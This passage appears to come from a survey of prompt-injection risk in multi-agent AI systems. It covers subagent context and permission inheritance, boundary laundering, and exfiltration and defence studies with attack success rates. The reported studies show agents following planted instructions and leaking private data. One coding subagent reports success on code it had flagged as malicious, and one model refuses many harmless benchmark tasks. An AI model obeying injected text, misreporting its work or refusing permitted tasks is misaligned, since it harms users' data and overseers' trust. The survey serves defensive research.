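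They add a rule that no parent may give a child a right that it does not hold itself:

rights(b) ⊆ rights(a)

This rule stops an agent from gaining power by creating a stronger subagent. But a compromised parent could still choose a role that gives the child all of the parent's rights. The main agent must also hold every right that any of its descendants will need, which is awkward if the main agent is the one most exposed to untrusted text.

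The remedy for stale copies is a shared log of changes that agents can add to but not edit. If the parent discovers a bad segment, the software records that it has been revoked. Before a child acts on an inherited item c, it checks the log:

c is valid ⇔ the log has no revocation of c's segment later than t₀

A revocation would disable the planted instruction in every running child at once, but someone has to notice the instruction first, and by then a child may have acted on it. The check also covers only the copied segment, not anything the child has since written under its influence.

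If the child itself has to respond to the log, its response depends on the model. The researchers therefore suggest a stronger version in which the software refuses any action based on outdated information.

The paper explains how each remedy would have stopped the matching demonstration, but it does not report building the remedies and repeating the tests, so the case for them rests on reasoning from the model. It also gives no measurements of cost, delay or lost utility. The filter in particular could make subagents less useful by withholding something they need.

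### What Claude Code passes on

Claude Code has both kinds of subagent. An ordinary one starts with a fresh context and does not see the conversation, the files Claude has already read or the skills it has used. Anthropic lists what it does receive:

- its own system prompt and basic details of its environment;
- a task message that Claude writes;
- the user's and project's standing instructions, from files called CLAUDE.md;
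- a snapshot of the state of the code repository;
- any skills that its definition names, and sometimes a list of other agents it can message.

Two built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, start without the standing instructions and the snapshot. Developers can also exclude most standing instructions from their own subagents, though an organisation's managed rules normally still load.

A fresh context may also contain text from earlier sessions. Developers can give a subagent a memory folder that lasts between conversations, and each new instance starts with up to 200 lines or 25KB of notes from it. A bad note could affect later subagents that never received the conversation it came from.

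Tools are much less separate than context. Ordinary subagents run in the background by default, which shortens the list of tools they inherit, but they can read and edit files, run shell commands, search the web, fetch web pages and use every connected MCP tool. Unless the developer narrows this list, a subagent with a fresh context can still read private files and send data out.

Subagents mostly inherit the main conversation's permissions as well. If the main conversation accepts file edits automatically or skips permission prompts altogether, its subagents do the same, and Claude Code ignores any stricter setting in a subagent's own definition. If the user approves a background subagent's request for the rest of the session, that permission also applies to the main conversation.

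Claude Code does not follow the rule that a subagent may never have more rights than its parent. A developer can define a subagent in advance with access to an MCP server that the main conversation cannot use. Because the developer, not the parent agent, grants this access, the risk differs from the one the rule addresses. The parent can still ask the subagent to use the server's tools.

A fork, the other kind of subagent, receives its parent's entire conversation, system prompt and tools. Claude Code enabled forks by default in interactive terminal sessions in version 2.1.232 and generally in version 2.1.302. Claude can start a fork without being asked, but users can turn this off. A fork cannot create further forks, so Claude Code does not copy a conversation from one fork to another. Ordinary subagents can create their own subagents, up to three levels below the main conversation.

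### What OpenAI's products pass on

A new subagent in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inherits the parent's sandbox policy, according to the May 2026 version of *Subagents*. The subagent also inherits the parent's model, MCP servers and skills unless its own definition sets them.

In Codex's default sandbox mode, network access is off until the user enables it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A subagent therefore starts without it. However, Codex also applies any changes the user has made during the session to new subagents, even if a subagent's definition has other defaults. A user who loosens the parent's permissions for one step may also loosen them for later subagents.

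Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, reports that subagents cannot relax the sandbox policy they inherit, so for the sandbox, Codex does enforce the rule that a child has no more rights than its parent. Vaughan also describes a setting, available by June 2026, that lets Codex create subagents without a user request. In May, Codex created them only when the user asked.

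Shi, a blogger who read Codex's public source code, found that a new subagent can inherit none of the conversation history, all of it, or the last N turns. These options correspond closely to the three modes in Cai, Zhang and Hei's model. However, the last-N option selects turns by age, so it would copy an injection from a page that the agent has just read.

In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, participants reported that Codex copied all of the parent's retained history to a new subagent unless the parent asked for less. As of August 2026, they had found no setting that changed this default. They suggested instructing the main agent to request no history each time, but this relies on the model to comply, and a model under an attacker's influence might not.

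Copying has already caused a fault by accident. The makers of Trellis, a third-party tool that works with Codex, describe a subagent that saw its parent's records of creating subagents and a rule to wait for subagents to finish. The subagent applied the rule to itself and stalled. As in the OpenClaw test, the subagent followed a rule meant for its parent, but this time nobody had intended it to.

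In a note on the OpenAI code change *Add MultiAgentV2 root and subagent context hints*, jif-oai warns that a subagent with copied history can see stale or conflicting developer guidance. The change gives main agents and subagents separate startup instructions, which should reduce confusion between their roles but doesn't remove untrusted text from the history.

It is unclear how much of the raw material Codex copies. A forum participant thought it filtered out tool-call records, but Trellis's developers found that at least some of them reached the child. They may have looked at different versions. This matters because web pages enter an agent's context as tool results.

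OpenAI also offers subagents to developers through its Responses API. *Multi-agent*, OpenAI's July 2026 guide to the feature, says that each subagent keeps its own context but can use every tool in the developer's request. The system sets no limit on the depth of the subagent tree.

The October 2026 guide to OpenAI's Agents API, also called *Multi-agent*, is more specific about credentials. Subagents inherit the configured MCP tools and their credentials, along with the web search settings. They do not support function tools, which the developer's own software runs. If the developer provides an environment for files and commands, all the agents share it, so a subagent can read a file its parent saved even if it received none of the parent's conversation.

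| Product | Context at the start | Tools and credentials | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary subagent (November 2026) | Fresh, with a task message and usually standing instructions | Most of the main conversation's tools | Web search and page fetching by default |
| Claude Code, fork (November 2026) | The whole conversation | Exactly the parent's tools | Whatever those tools allow |
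| Codex (May to August 2026) | The parent's retained history by default, according to users | The parent's MCP servers and skills, unless its definition sets others | The parent's sandbox, with the network off by default |
| Responses API (July 2026) | Its own context | Every tool in the request | Any web tools in the request |
| Agents API (October 2026) | Its own context | MCP tools and their credentials | The parent's web search settings |

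All five products pass on most or all of the parent's tools by default. They differ much more in how they treat the conversation.

### Copying or starting fresh

The reasons for copying the parent's context are mainly practical. A subagent that knows what the user asked for and what the parent has tried needs less explanation and is less likely to repeat work. A fresh subagent may need time to gather information its parent already has. Anthropic recommends forks when any other subagent would need too much background, or when the user wants to try several approaches from the same starting point.

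Copying the main agent's context can also preserve safeguards. If the user has told the main agent never to touch a certain folder, a fork inherits that instruction, but a fresh subagent may not. Anthropic advises users to have such rules restated in the task when they matter to a subagent that doesn't receive the standing instructions. A fresh start can remove useful restrictions along with harmful text, which is a reason to enforce the important ones in software.

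One reason to start a subagent with a fresh context is quality. OpenAI's conceptual guide to Codex's subagents, also titled *Subagents*, gives two reasons to move noisy work out of the main conversation: "context pollution", in which intermediate output buries useful information, and "context rot", in which a model becomes less reliable as its context fills with less relevant material. The same reasons suggest that a subagent with a narrow task should not start with a long, mostly irrelevant history.

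Copying a conversation into a subagent seems to save money only when the subagent needs that history, and to waste money otherwise. Anthropic says that a fork costs less than a fresh subagent for a task that needs the same context, because the fork can reuse text that the model has already processed. The Codex user who began the forum thread compared two machines with the same setup. One had created 360 subagents from a long conversation, and the other had created 352 from a new session. The first used 2.6 times as much of the usage allowance. This is one informal comparison, but it is consistent with Anthropic's claim.

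For security, a fresh context is the better default when the parent has read untrusted text or private data that the subagent does not need. It prevents the automatic spread that Cai, Zhang and Hei describe, and it leaves less to clean up if someone finds an injection later. It does little to limit the subagent's tools and credentials, which a developer has to restrict separately.

A subagent that inherits no history still receives information from its parent, because the parent writes the task description after reading whatever is in its own context. The Antigravity leak happened this way, through the address that the parent told its browser subagent to open.

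## Passing instructions and results between agents

A subagent normally treats its parent's message as a request from its user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this affects auto mode, where a classifier approves an agent's actions instead of the user. Inside a subagent, the parent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything it asks for looks fully authorised to the classifier. The subagent can't tell which words came from the user, which the parent wrote itself, and which the parent copied from a web page.

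In the threat model that *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes as standard, the earlier outputs of other agents are untrusted, just like web pages and email. These outputs include the results a subagent returns to its parent. In practice, a parent may be less careful with a report from a subagent that it instructed.

### Boundary laundering

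Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that a system is not secure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL, the design in which a planner writes a program without seeing any tool results. Data that one agent treats as untrusted can reach another agent as a trusted instruction, a failure they call boundary laundering.

Their example has three agents. An orchestrator takes the user's request and can call two subagents. The database agent can query a database, and the notification agent can send emails and Slack messages. A user asks for a summary of all the job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' data to an outside email address. The system then works as follows:

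1. The orchestrator's planner writes a program that fetches the records from the database agent, has a quarantined model summarise them, and asks the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent runs the query and returns the records. Its planner never sees them.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary, which still contains the planted instruction. The orchestrator's planner sees neither the records nor the summary.
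4. The orchestrator's program inserts the summary into the sentence that tells the notification agent what to do.
5. The notification agent's planner reads the whole sentence as its user's request. It writes a program that sends the Slack message and also emails the data to the attacker.

The orchestrator and the database agent ran the same programs they would have run without the attack. The notification agent also followed CaMeL's rules, since its planner read only the text it received as the user's request. The failure occurred in step 4, when an untrusted value became part of an instruction.

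None of the agents had a data policy, a rule that CaMeL can apply to a tool's arguments. If the notification agent trusted addresses in its user's request, a policy on email recipients would probably not have helped, because the agent had no record that this address came from the database.

### Why protecting each agent is not enough

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a more general result for systems in which the agents form a tree. The user talks only to the agent at the top, and every other agent takes instructions from a single parent, which calls it as a tool.

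A multi-agent system has control-flow integrity if all its tool calls follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Tool results may select a branch that is already in the plan, but they can't add a new one. CaMeL provides this property for a single agent.

The proof assumes that the agents are flexible enough to do two things:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some request makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
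- For any two of an agent's tools, and any arguments to the first, some request makes the agent call the first tool and then call the second with arguments that depend on the first result. Subagents count as tools here, and the two tools may be the same.

The claim is that a system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it. Let A be an agent with such a tool, T. There are two cases.

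**A has a subagent, B.** By the second assumption, some request makes A call T and then give B an instruction that depends on T's result. B therefore plans its actions from untrusted data.

If A has no subagent, it must have a parent, P. By the first assumption, some instruction q makes A call T and return the result to P. By the second assumption, some request makes P send q to A and then call A again with an instruction that depends on A's first answer. On the second call, A plans from untrusted data that it fetched itself.

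Splitting an agent from its tools does not protect it if results can flow back into instructions. Even in a system with one parent and one subagent, the parent can copy the result of one call into the instructions for a second, which hides where the data came from.

The claim shows only that some request breaks the property, not that most requests do or that a model will obey the untrusted text once its planner reads it. It also doesn't cover systems whose connections rule out the second assumption. If the software never lets a tool result into an instruction for another agent, neither case of the proof applies, though the system might still be insecure for another reason.

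### How multi-CaMeL separates instructions from data

Multi-CaMeL, the remedy that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, is itself a restriction of this kind. A parent calls a subagent with two arguments, a message and a set of variables. In the job-applicant example, the call would look roughly like this:

```
notification_agent(
    message   = "Send the summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables = {"summary": summary}
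)
```

The subagent's planner reads the message, which is the trusted channel. The variables carry anything that came from a tool. The message states that a summary exists, so the planner can write a program that fetches and sends it without seeing its contents. An instruction hidden in the summary would reach Julie as text in a Slack message without affecting what the notification agent does.

The parent's planner receives instructions to use the two channels correctly, but security doesn't depend on its compliance. CaMeL's interpreter already tracks where each value in a program came from. Multi-CaMeL adds two rules to it:

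- The message must not depend on any tool output.
- When a value passes to another agent, the record of its origin and permitted readers goes with it.

The first rule is enough for control-flow integrity. The top agent's plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, so the messages in it are trusted, and so are the plans that subagents make from them. The same reasoning applies at every level of the tree, so no untrusted text shapes the plan for the whole system. However, the rule excludes every tool result from the messages, even results that the developer has good reason to trust.

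The second rule lets agents apply data policies across the system. If the notification agent receives a record showing that a summary came from a private database, it can check whether the recipient may read the summary. If each agent uses CaMeL but they don't share records, that information is lost when the summary passes between agents.

### Attacks on MultiAgentDojo

To test the design, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the AgentDojo benchmark into MultiAgentDojo. It keeps the original 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals but divides each environment's tools among two to four subagents under an orchestrator. The workspace environment, for example, has separate agents for email, the calendar and the file drive. Without attacks or defences, the models completed about as many tasks as they did on AgentDojo, so dividing the tools did not make the tasks much harder.

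Each model faced 949 attacked task instances in each setting. The shares in which the attacker's goal succeeded were:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

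Most of the improvement came from putting CaMeL in each agent. Nine of 4,745 attacks (0.2%) still succeeded, all against two older models. But all nine were cases of boundary laundering, the failure the theory predicts.

In one case, a user asked for feedback to be sent to two people about their websites. The orchestrator copied the text of a website into its instruction to the Slack agent. The Slack agent's planner then followed an instruction in that text and sent a link to somebody else.

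Nine successes is probably a poor estimate of the risk, because the attacker goals come from a benchmark for single agents. An attacker who knew how the agents were connected might write text that was more likely to be passed from one agent to another. Multi-CaMeL's zero successes have the same limitation, although the interpreter's rule is a reason, independent of the benchmark, to expect few.

### What the separation costs

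Peters-Gill and colleagues measured utility on MultiAgentDojo without attacks, and on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator and four subagents carry out industrial maintenance tasks. They left out 29 of AssetOpsBench's 141 tasks because the data needed to complete them doesn't exist. The shares of tasks completed were:

| Model | AssetOps, no CaMeL | AssetOps, CaMeL in each | AssetOps, multi-CaMeL | Dojo, no CaMeL | Dojo, CaMeL in each | Dojo, multi-CaMeL |
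|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

On AssetOpsBench, running CaMeL in each agent lowered performance by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models tested, the average drop was 13.4 points with CaMeL in each agent, and multi-CaMeL added less than one point to that.

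The 3.2 figure averages very different results. GPT-4.1 lost another 16 points, while two models scored slightly higher with multi-CaMeL, probably by chance. On MultiAgentDojo, the extra loss averaged almost 9 points. Stronger models seem to lose less, but not uniformly. On AssetOpsBench, GPT-5.5 lost 8 points in total with multi-CaMeL, and Fable 5 lost over 20.

Fable 5's MultiAgentDojo scores are hard to interpret because it often refused harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that it refused 52 of the 97 tasks with no attack present. Some of these refusals probably came from runs with CaMeL, since the model completed 67 tasks without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that Fable 5 associated the environment with prompt-injection testing. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

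Most of the other failures came from having to write the plan before seeing any data. Planners also failed to catch substituted data. On AssetOpsBench, a subagent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for a different machine or period, and the parent's program used it as if it were the requested data.

Some of the successes are questionable too. In one multi-CaMeL run of the website-feedback task, the orchestrator's planner could not see either website, so it wrote compliments on their design and content in advance. The system sent the compliments, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the task as completed.

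### What untrusted data can still change

Multi-CaMeL stops untrusted data from adding steps to the plan, but the data can still determine which of the planned steps run, as the false cookie notice did in Foerster and colleagues' test. This is called branch steering. Between agents, it can determine which of several planned instructions a subagent receives.

Untrusted data can also change what agents send and to whom. In the same multi-CaMeL run of the feedback task, the orchestrator extracted one person's email address from her website and passed it in a variable to the Slack agent, which invited that address to the workspace. Anyone able to edit the page could have replaced the address with their own. Stopping this requires a data policy, and Peters-Gill and colleagues tested their systems without any. No attack reached its goal on this benchmark, but that result does not measure how well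 data policies would work between agents.

Garby and others found that CaMeL's interpreter can also miss implicit flows. A variable may keep its trusted label even when untrusted data determined whether the program changed it. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so a message could depend on untrusted data without the interpreter detecting it. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the interpreter detects every such dependency.

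The guarantee also applies only to agents arranged in a tree. Many systems let agents write to shared memory, message one another directly or take work from several parents. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that an agent with several parents could start a new conversation for each, because keeping the old one might expose its planner to earlier untrusted results. They give no proof for shared memory or direct messages, but propose that information should not become more trusted merely because it has passed from one agent to another.

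### When a subagent's report misleads its parent

In multi-CaMeL, the parent's program stores a subagent's result in a variable that the parent's planner can't read. Most agents lack this separation, so the result goes straight into the parent's context. Researchers have shown several ways this can go wrong.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) examines the status reports that agents use to coordinate their work. An orchestrator chooses its next step based on whether a subagent succeeded and, if it didn't, what went wrong. In the paper's attack, a subagent opened a malicious file or web page containing a false error report and passed the report on to the orchestrator. The orchestrator treated the report as genuine and called another agent, which ran the attacker's code. The paper describes this as laundering the attacker's request through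 a trusted agent.

Across five configurations of three open-source frameworks, a malicious web page succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials on average, while older injection attacks succeeded in at most 1%. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and their smaller versions, all from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. In one framework, CrewAI, a variant designed to steal private data succeeded in 3% to 65% of trials, depending on the models and whether the attack arrived in a file or on a web page.

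A subagent's caution did not always protect the system. In several CrewAI runs, a coding agent identified the code as malicious and wrote warnings in it, but reported success without mentioning the danger. The orchestrator then had the code run.

#### OMNI-Leak

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) showed how a misleading report can defeat access control. The system in the paper has an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The database has a public table and a private one. The database agent can open the private table only when the user has permission, so an attacker without permission can't get the private data by asking for it.

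The attacker plants an instruction in the public table. Later, a user with permission to read the private table asks a harmless question, such as which department a colleague works in. The database agent reads the instruction while looking up the answer, opens the private table and includes the employees' private data in its report. The report also causes the orchestrator to have the notification agent email the data to the attacker. Access control didn't block any of this because every access was within the user's rights.

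Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models, which are now old. GPT-4.1-mini leaked data about once in every four to nine questions, depending on the database and whether the attacker knew its structure. The rate for o4-mini was one in 500 in one setting and zero in the others. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in this setup. Even one leak in 500 questions could matter at work, since 100 employees who each asked one question a day would ask 500 in five days.

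A strong orchestrator did not make up for weak subagents. When Naik and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini for the subagents, an attack succeeded about once in 6 to 16 questions. The database agent had paraphrased the planted instruction, so the orchestrator never received the suspicious wording that might have alerted it. With the models swapped, attacks succeeded at most once in 84 questions.

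Unlike the job-applicant example, the OMNI-Leak attack has to take over the database agent, which would otherwise never open the private table. Running CaMeL in each agent can prevent that. Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt the OMNI-Leak system with GPT-5.2 and this defense, and no attack succeeded in five trials. The test was very small, but the result fits the theory because the database agent's planner wrote its query before any text from the table could influence it.

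#### False records and lost evidence

A report can mislead a parent agent without containing any instruction. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this in unmodified versions of Claude Code and Codex. They wrote 180 fictional facts and stored a genuine record of each, along with forged records that contradicted it. The forgeries had visible warning signs, including the absence of a reference line that every genuine record had. The agent then had to answer a question about the fact.

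In Claude Code, Opus 5 gave the forged answer to 1 of 180 questions when it read the files itself, and to 75 when it had to rely on a subagent running the weaker Haiku 4.5. In Codex, with another kind of forgery, the number rose from 0 to 44 when the stronger model delegated to a weaker one. There were almost no errors (0 and 1) when subagents were as strong as their parents, so delegation alone did not cause the increase.

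The summaries often left out evidence that something was wrong. When Opus 5 read the Claude Code forgery directly, it noticed the missing reference line every time. Haiku's reports mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 cases. The parent then gave the forged answer in 21 of those 96 cases, and in 54 of the other 84. But with a different forgery, leaving out the warning made no clear difference, so the omissions may not fully explain why the parent gave forged answers.

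The paper's title slightly overstates the result. Haiku alone gave the forged answer to 136 questions, compared with 75 for the combined system, so the stronger parent corrected some errors. The effect also depends on the kind of forgery. Codex's stronger model accepted one kind in 172 of 180 cases without any subagent, so delegation could do little to increase the number.

Giving the parent agent access to the original evidence reduced errors. In a simulated chain of agents, five models that saw only a misled agent's report repeated the error in 95% to 98% of trials. When they also received the source, none was wrong in 780 trials. When agents searched real files, a verifier that required a quotation from the original record reduced errors from 15 in 40 to 3 in 40. A verifier that was told only that the files might be unreliable reduced them to 1 in 40.

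If a subagent returns the source, the parent reads the untrusted text that the subagent was supposed to keep out of the parent's context. This is acceptable if the parent only has to answer a question, but riskier if it can also send emails.

### Labelling and checking returned results

Labels offer a more reliable way to limit what a report can do. *APPA* (2026) describes a rule for the moment when a parent accepts a value v from a subagent. In the notation used earlier for taint tracking, the parent's label ℓ changes to

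ℓ ⊔ label(v)

If a subagent has read an untrusted page, accepting its summary makes the parent's context untrusted too. A new subagent also starts with its parent's label, so a parent can't avoid a restriction by delegating the work.

The parent can avoid the new label by not reading the result. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a subagent runs in an isolated block and returns its result as a labelled value that the parent can pass on without opening. Unlike the quarantined model in the Dual LLM pattern, this subagent can use tools, though its tools become more restricted once it has read untrusted data. For example, it could look up the information needed for a direct message and write the text without tainting the parent.

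Claude Code's auto mode relies on a classifier instead. Before a parent delegates a task, the classifier checks whether the task goes beyond what the user asked for, and can refuse it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case it was hijacked by a page it read. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the result but still delivers it, so the parent reads the suspicious report and has to decide how far to trust it.

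### Signed messages and checks on the final action

Agents can also sign their messages so that recipients can verify who sent them. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that signing reduced the success rate of injections between agents from 31% to 2.8% in a six-agent system, where recipients checked each signature and set unsigned messages aside. Signing stops an attacker from impersonating another agent, but it would not have prevented the leak in the job-applicant example, because the orchestrator did send the instruction and its signature would have been valid.

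*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an approving agent fails completely. A supervisor passes each task to a researcher, then to a validator, and then to an executor that can change a database. The executor acts only if it has a signed token, valid once and only for that task, and permission from a separate policy written in ordinary code.

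In the first attack, Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with a routine that held the signing key and forged approvals. The executor carried out every unsafe action without the two checks and none with them, although the validator was compromised in every trial.

The executor stopped every attack when it checked only the policy, but none when it checked only the token, because the attacker had the key and could sign anything. Signatures would be more useful against an attacker without the key, but Safin and colleagues did not test that case.

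In the second attack, the researcher retrieved a document that contained a false claim of approval. The claim never led the validator to approve an unsafe task, but it did lead the validator to reject 49% of the legitimate ones. When another model removed such claims before they reached the validator, these wrongful rejections fell to 7%. The validator then approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, and the policy blocked those.

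This is encouraging but limited evidence for checking the final action independently of the agents that proposed it. The test used 60 tasks and one model, Gemma 4 31B. In most runs, the policy was a copy of the labels that marked each task as safe or unsafe, so it could not be wrong. A second policy, which allowed only certain actions on certain resources, did equally well, but the same researchers wrote both that policy and the tasks. The policy also checks only whether an action is allowed, not where its contents came from. If an agent is permitted to email customers, such a policy might let through an email containing private data.

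#### Preserving security information along the way

A final check on an action needs accurate information about it. *SafeFlow* (2026) carries taint through delegated tasks and messages between agents, and holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole path. In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) consider how information about an action can be lost when several separate controls handle the same request.

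Suppose a policy service approves a payment to a merchant listed under a short name. An attacker has compromised the component that replaces the name with an account number, so it supplies the attacker's account and signs the result. The final check finds a valid signature and a permitted type of payment, so the money goes to the attacker. Each control worked as designed, but none checked that the account number belonged to the approved merchant.

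Zheng and Yang would give each component i a contract with four parts:

Cᵢ = (Aᵢ, Gᵢ, Pᵢ, Mᵢ)

Aᵢ is what the component may assume about its input, and Gᵢ is what it guarantees about its output. Pᵢ lists the fields it must leave unchanged, and Mᵢ lists the changes it may make, with a rule for verifying each one. In the payment example, the component may replace the merchant's name only if a trusted directory has signed a statement linking it to that account. The last component checks the whole chain before anything happens and confirms that nobody has withdrawn or already used the approval.

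Their prototype allowed no harmful actions in 2,560 simulated attacks. The best incomplete configuration allowed them in 65.6% of attacks. It checked the policy in the middle and the exact action at the end, but not the step between them. The full prototype also completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for further approval. Creating and checking a full chain took a median of about 7 milliseconds.

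Zheng and Yang, who run the security company ZAST.AI, designed both the 32 kinds of fault and the weaker configurations, and the test involved no language model. It therefore shows that the prototype enforces its own rules and that removing some of them reopens particular gaps. A contract, like a label, also depends on accurate information. If the trusted directory links the merchant to the wrong account, the prototype will approve the payment.

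## Limiting where agents can connect

An attacker who has misled every agent in a system still needs a connection to send data out. Operating systems, firewalls and browsers can block a connection without using a model, so these controls don't depend on whether the agent recognises an attack.

### Reading a page also sends a request

To read a web page, an agent sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and whoever runs the server can usually see that address in its logs. A tool that only reads the web can therefore send data out in the address, as Antigravity's browser subagent did. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that the user may not notice, because software can request an address in the background to load an image or preview a link.

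Sometimes a messaging app makes the request instead of the agent. PromptArmor points out that apps such as Telegram and Slack preview the links in messages. If an agent's reply contains a link with private data in its address, the app may request that address as soon as the reply arrives, before anyone clicks the link.

ChatGPT checks the exact address, not just the site's reputation. It opens an address automatically if the address appears in OpenAI's index of public addresses. A crawler builds this index without access to anyone's conversations, so an address in it is unlikely to contain the user's data. If the address isn't in the index, ChatGPT tries a different site or shows the user a warning. Users may therefore see extra warnings for legitimate pages that the crawler has not seen. The check also doesn't establish that a page's content is safe to read. OpenAI's *Designing agents to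 resist prompt injection* describes the same mechanism for navigation in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and for searches in ChatGPT's Deep Research.

Anthropic also designed Claude's web-fetching tool to prevent such leaks, but Willison reported in 2026 that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in the design.

### Network rules compared with prompts

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent leaks data this way and which defences stop it. The agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model that is now old. The researchers put a secret in its context and always asked it to summarise a page. The software loaded the page automatically, and the page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server that the researchers controlled.

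They placed the instruction in one of four parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and had the agent send the secret in one request or several. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The server received a request in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), but in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks the agent's final answer looked normal, so checking only the answers would have missed them.

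The researchers then tested defences on one of the simplest combinations, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A system prompt that forbids following web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of sites | 100% | 0% |
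| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

With the allowlist, the agent tried to leak the secret in every run but never succeeded, because ordinary code checked the destination before the tool connected. The system prompt and the markers only added advice to the same context as the attacker's text, so the model still had to decide which to follow.

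The filter results are harder to interpret. A filter that inspects a request after the model has written it should not change how often the model tries, yet attempts fell sharply with two of the filters. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when a filter is active, but do not explain how the model would know that one is. The filter for suspicious addresses also had an easy task, because the attack's address contained a word on the filter's forbidden list.

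The test made the attack easier by using a minimal system prompt and placing the secret in the context beforehand, so the 88.1% result is weak evidence about stronger models. It also favoured the allowlist, because the researchers deliberately chose a destination that no reasonable list would include. They warn that an attacker could use a compromised site that is on the list, or a trusted site that redirects visitors to other sites.

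### No network by default

The strictest control is to give the agent no network access. Codex starts this way on a user's own computer, and OpenAI says Codex asks for approval before running a command that needs the network. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that in the cloud version, setup scripts run with full internet access to install what the task requires. Codex then turns off that access before the agent starts.

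Under these settings, a misled agent can't use commands to send anything over the network. It also can't install a missing library or call an outside service, so the developer has to anticipate what it will need or approve exceptions. Those exceptions are the main weakness. On a user's computer, Codex has a separate proxy feature that restricts which sites commands can reach. A user who turns on network access without this feature gives commands unrestricted access.

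Web search can work without live connections. By default, Codex searches an index of pages that OpenAI maintains. ChatGPT does the same in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says no live request leaves OpenAI's network when ChatGPT browses this way. The results may be out of date or missing, and a stored page can still contain an injection.

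According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also turns off Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads for data analysis, and ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies. It doesn't block every way for data to get out. Company administrators can enable connected apps, though OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything unless they are confident that an attacker couldn't see the result. The setting also doesn't affect Codex's network access.

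### Allowlists and public places on allowed sites

An allowlist is less restrictive than blocking all network access. Codex's cloud version has a preset list of 71 domains that developers commonly need. Users can also restrict the agent to the types of web request that normally only read data. This blocks ordinary uploads, but the agent can still send data out by including it in the address of a page it requests.

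OpenAI allows its own staff's Codex agents to connect to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI, 2026). This suits coding, where an agent needs mostly the same sites every day. For general browsing, OpenAI thinks strict lists of allowed sites could cause confirmation fatigue.

Even a correct list controls only which site receives the data, not who can read it there. The preset list includes github.com, for example, so it would not stop an attack like the one Willison described, in which private code is leaked through a public pull request. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as github.com can create a path for exfiltration.

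An agent can leak private data through a destination it is allowed to reach. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, a Noma Security demonstration on GitHub's own agent platform, disclosed in July 2026. In it, a public issue steered an agent that could read private repositories and post a public comment. Antigravity's default list of allowed destinations had a similar weakness, because it included a service on which anyone could collect requests. Preventing such leaks requires a rule about what the content is and who may read it, such as a confidentiality policy on the tool call.

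### A proxy outside the agent's reach

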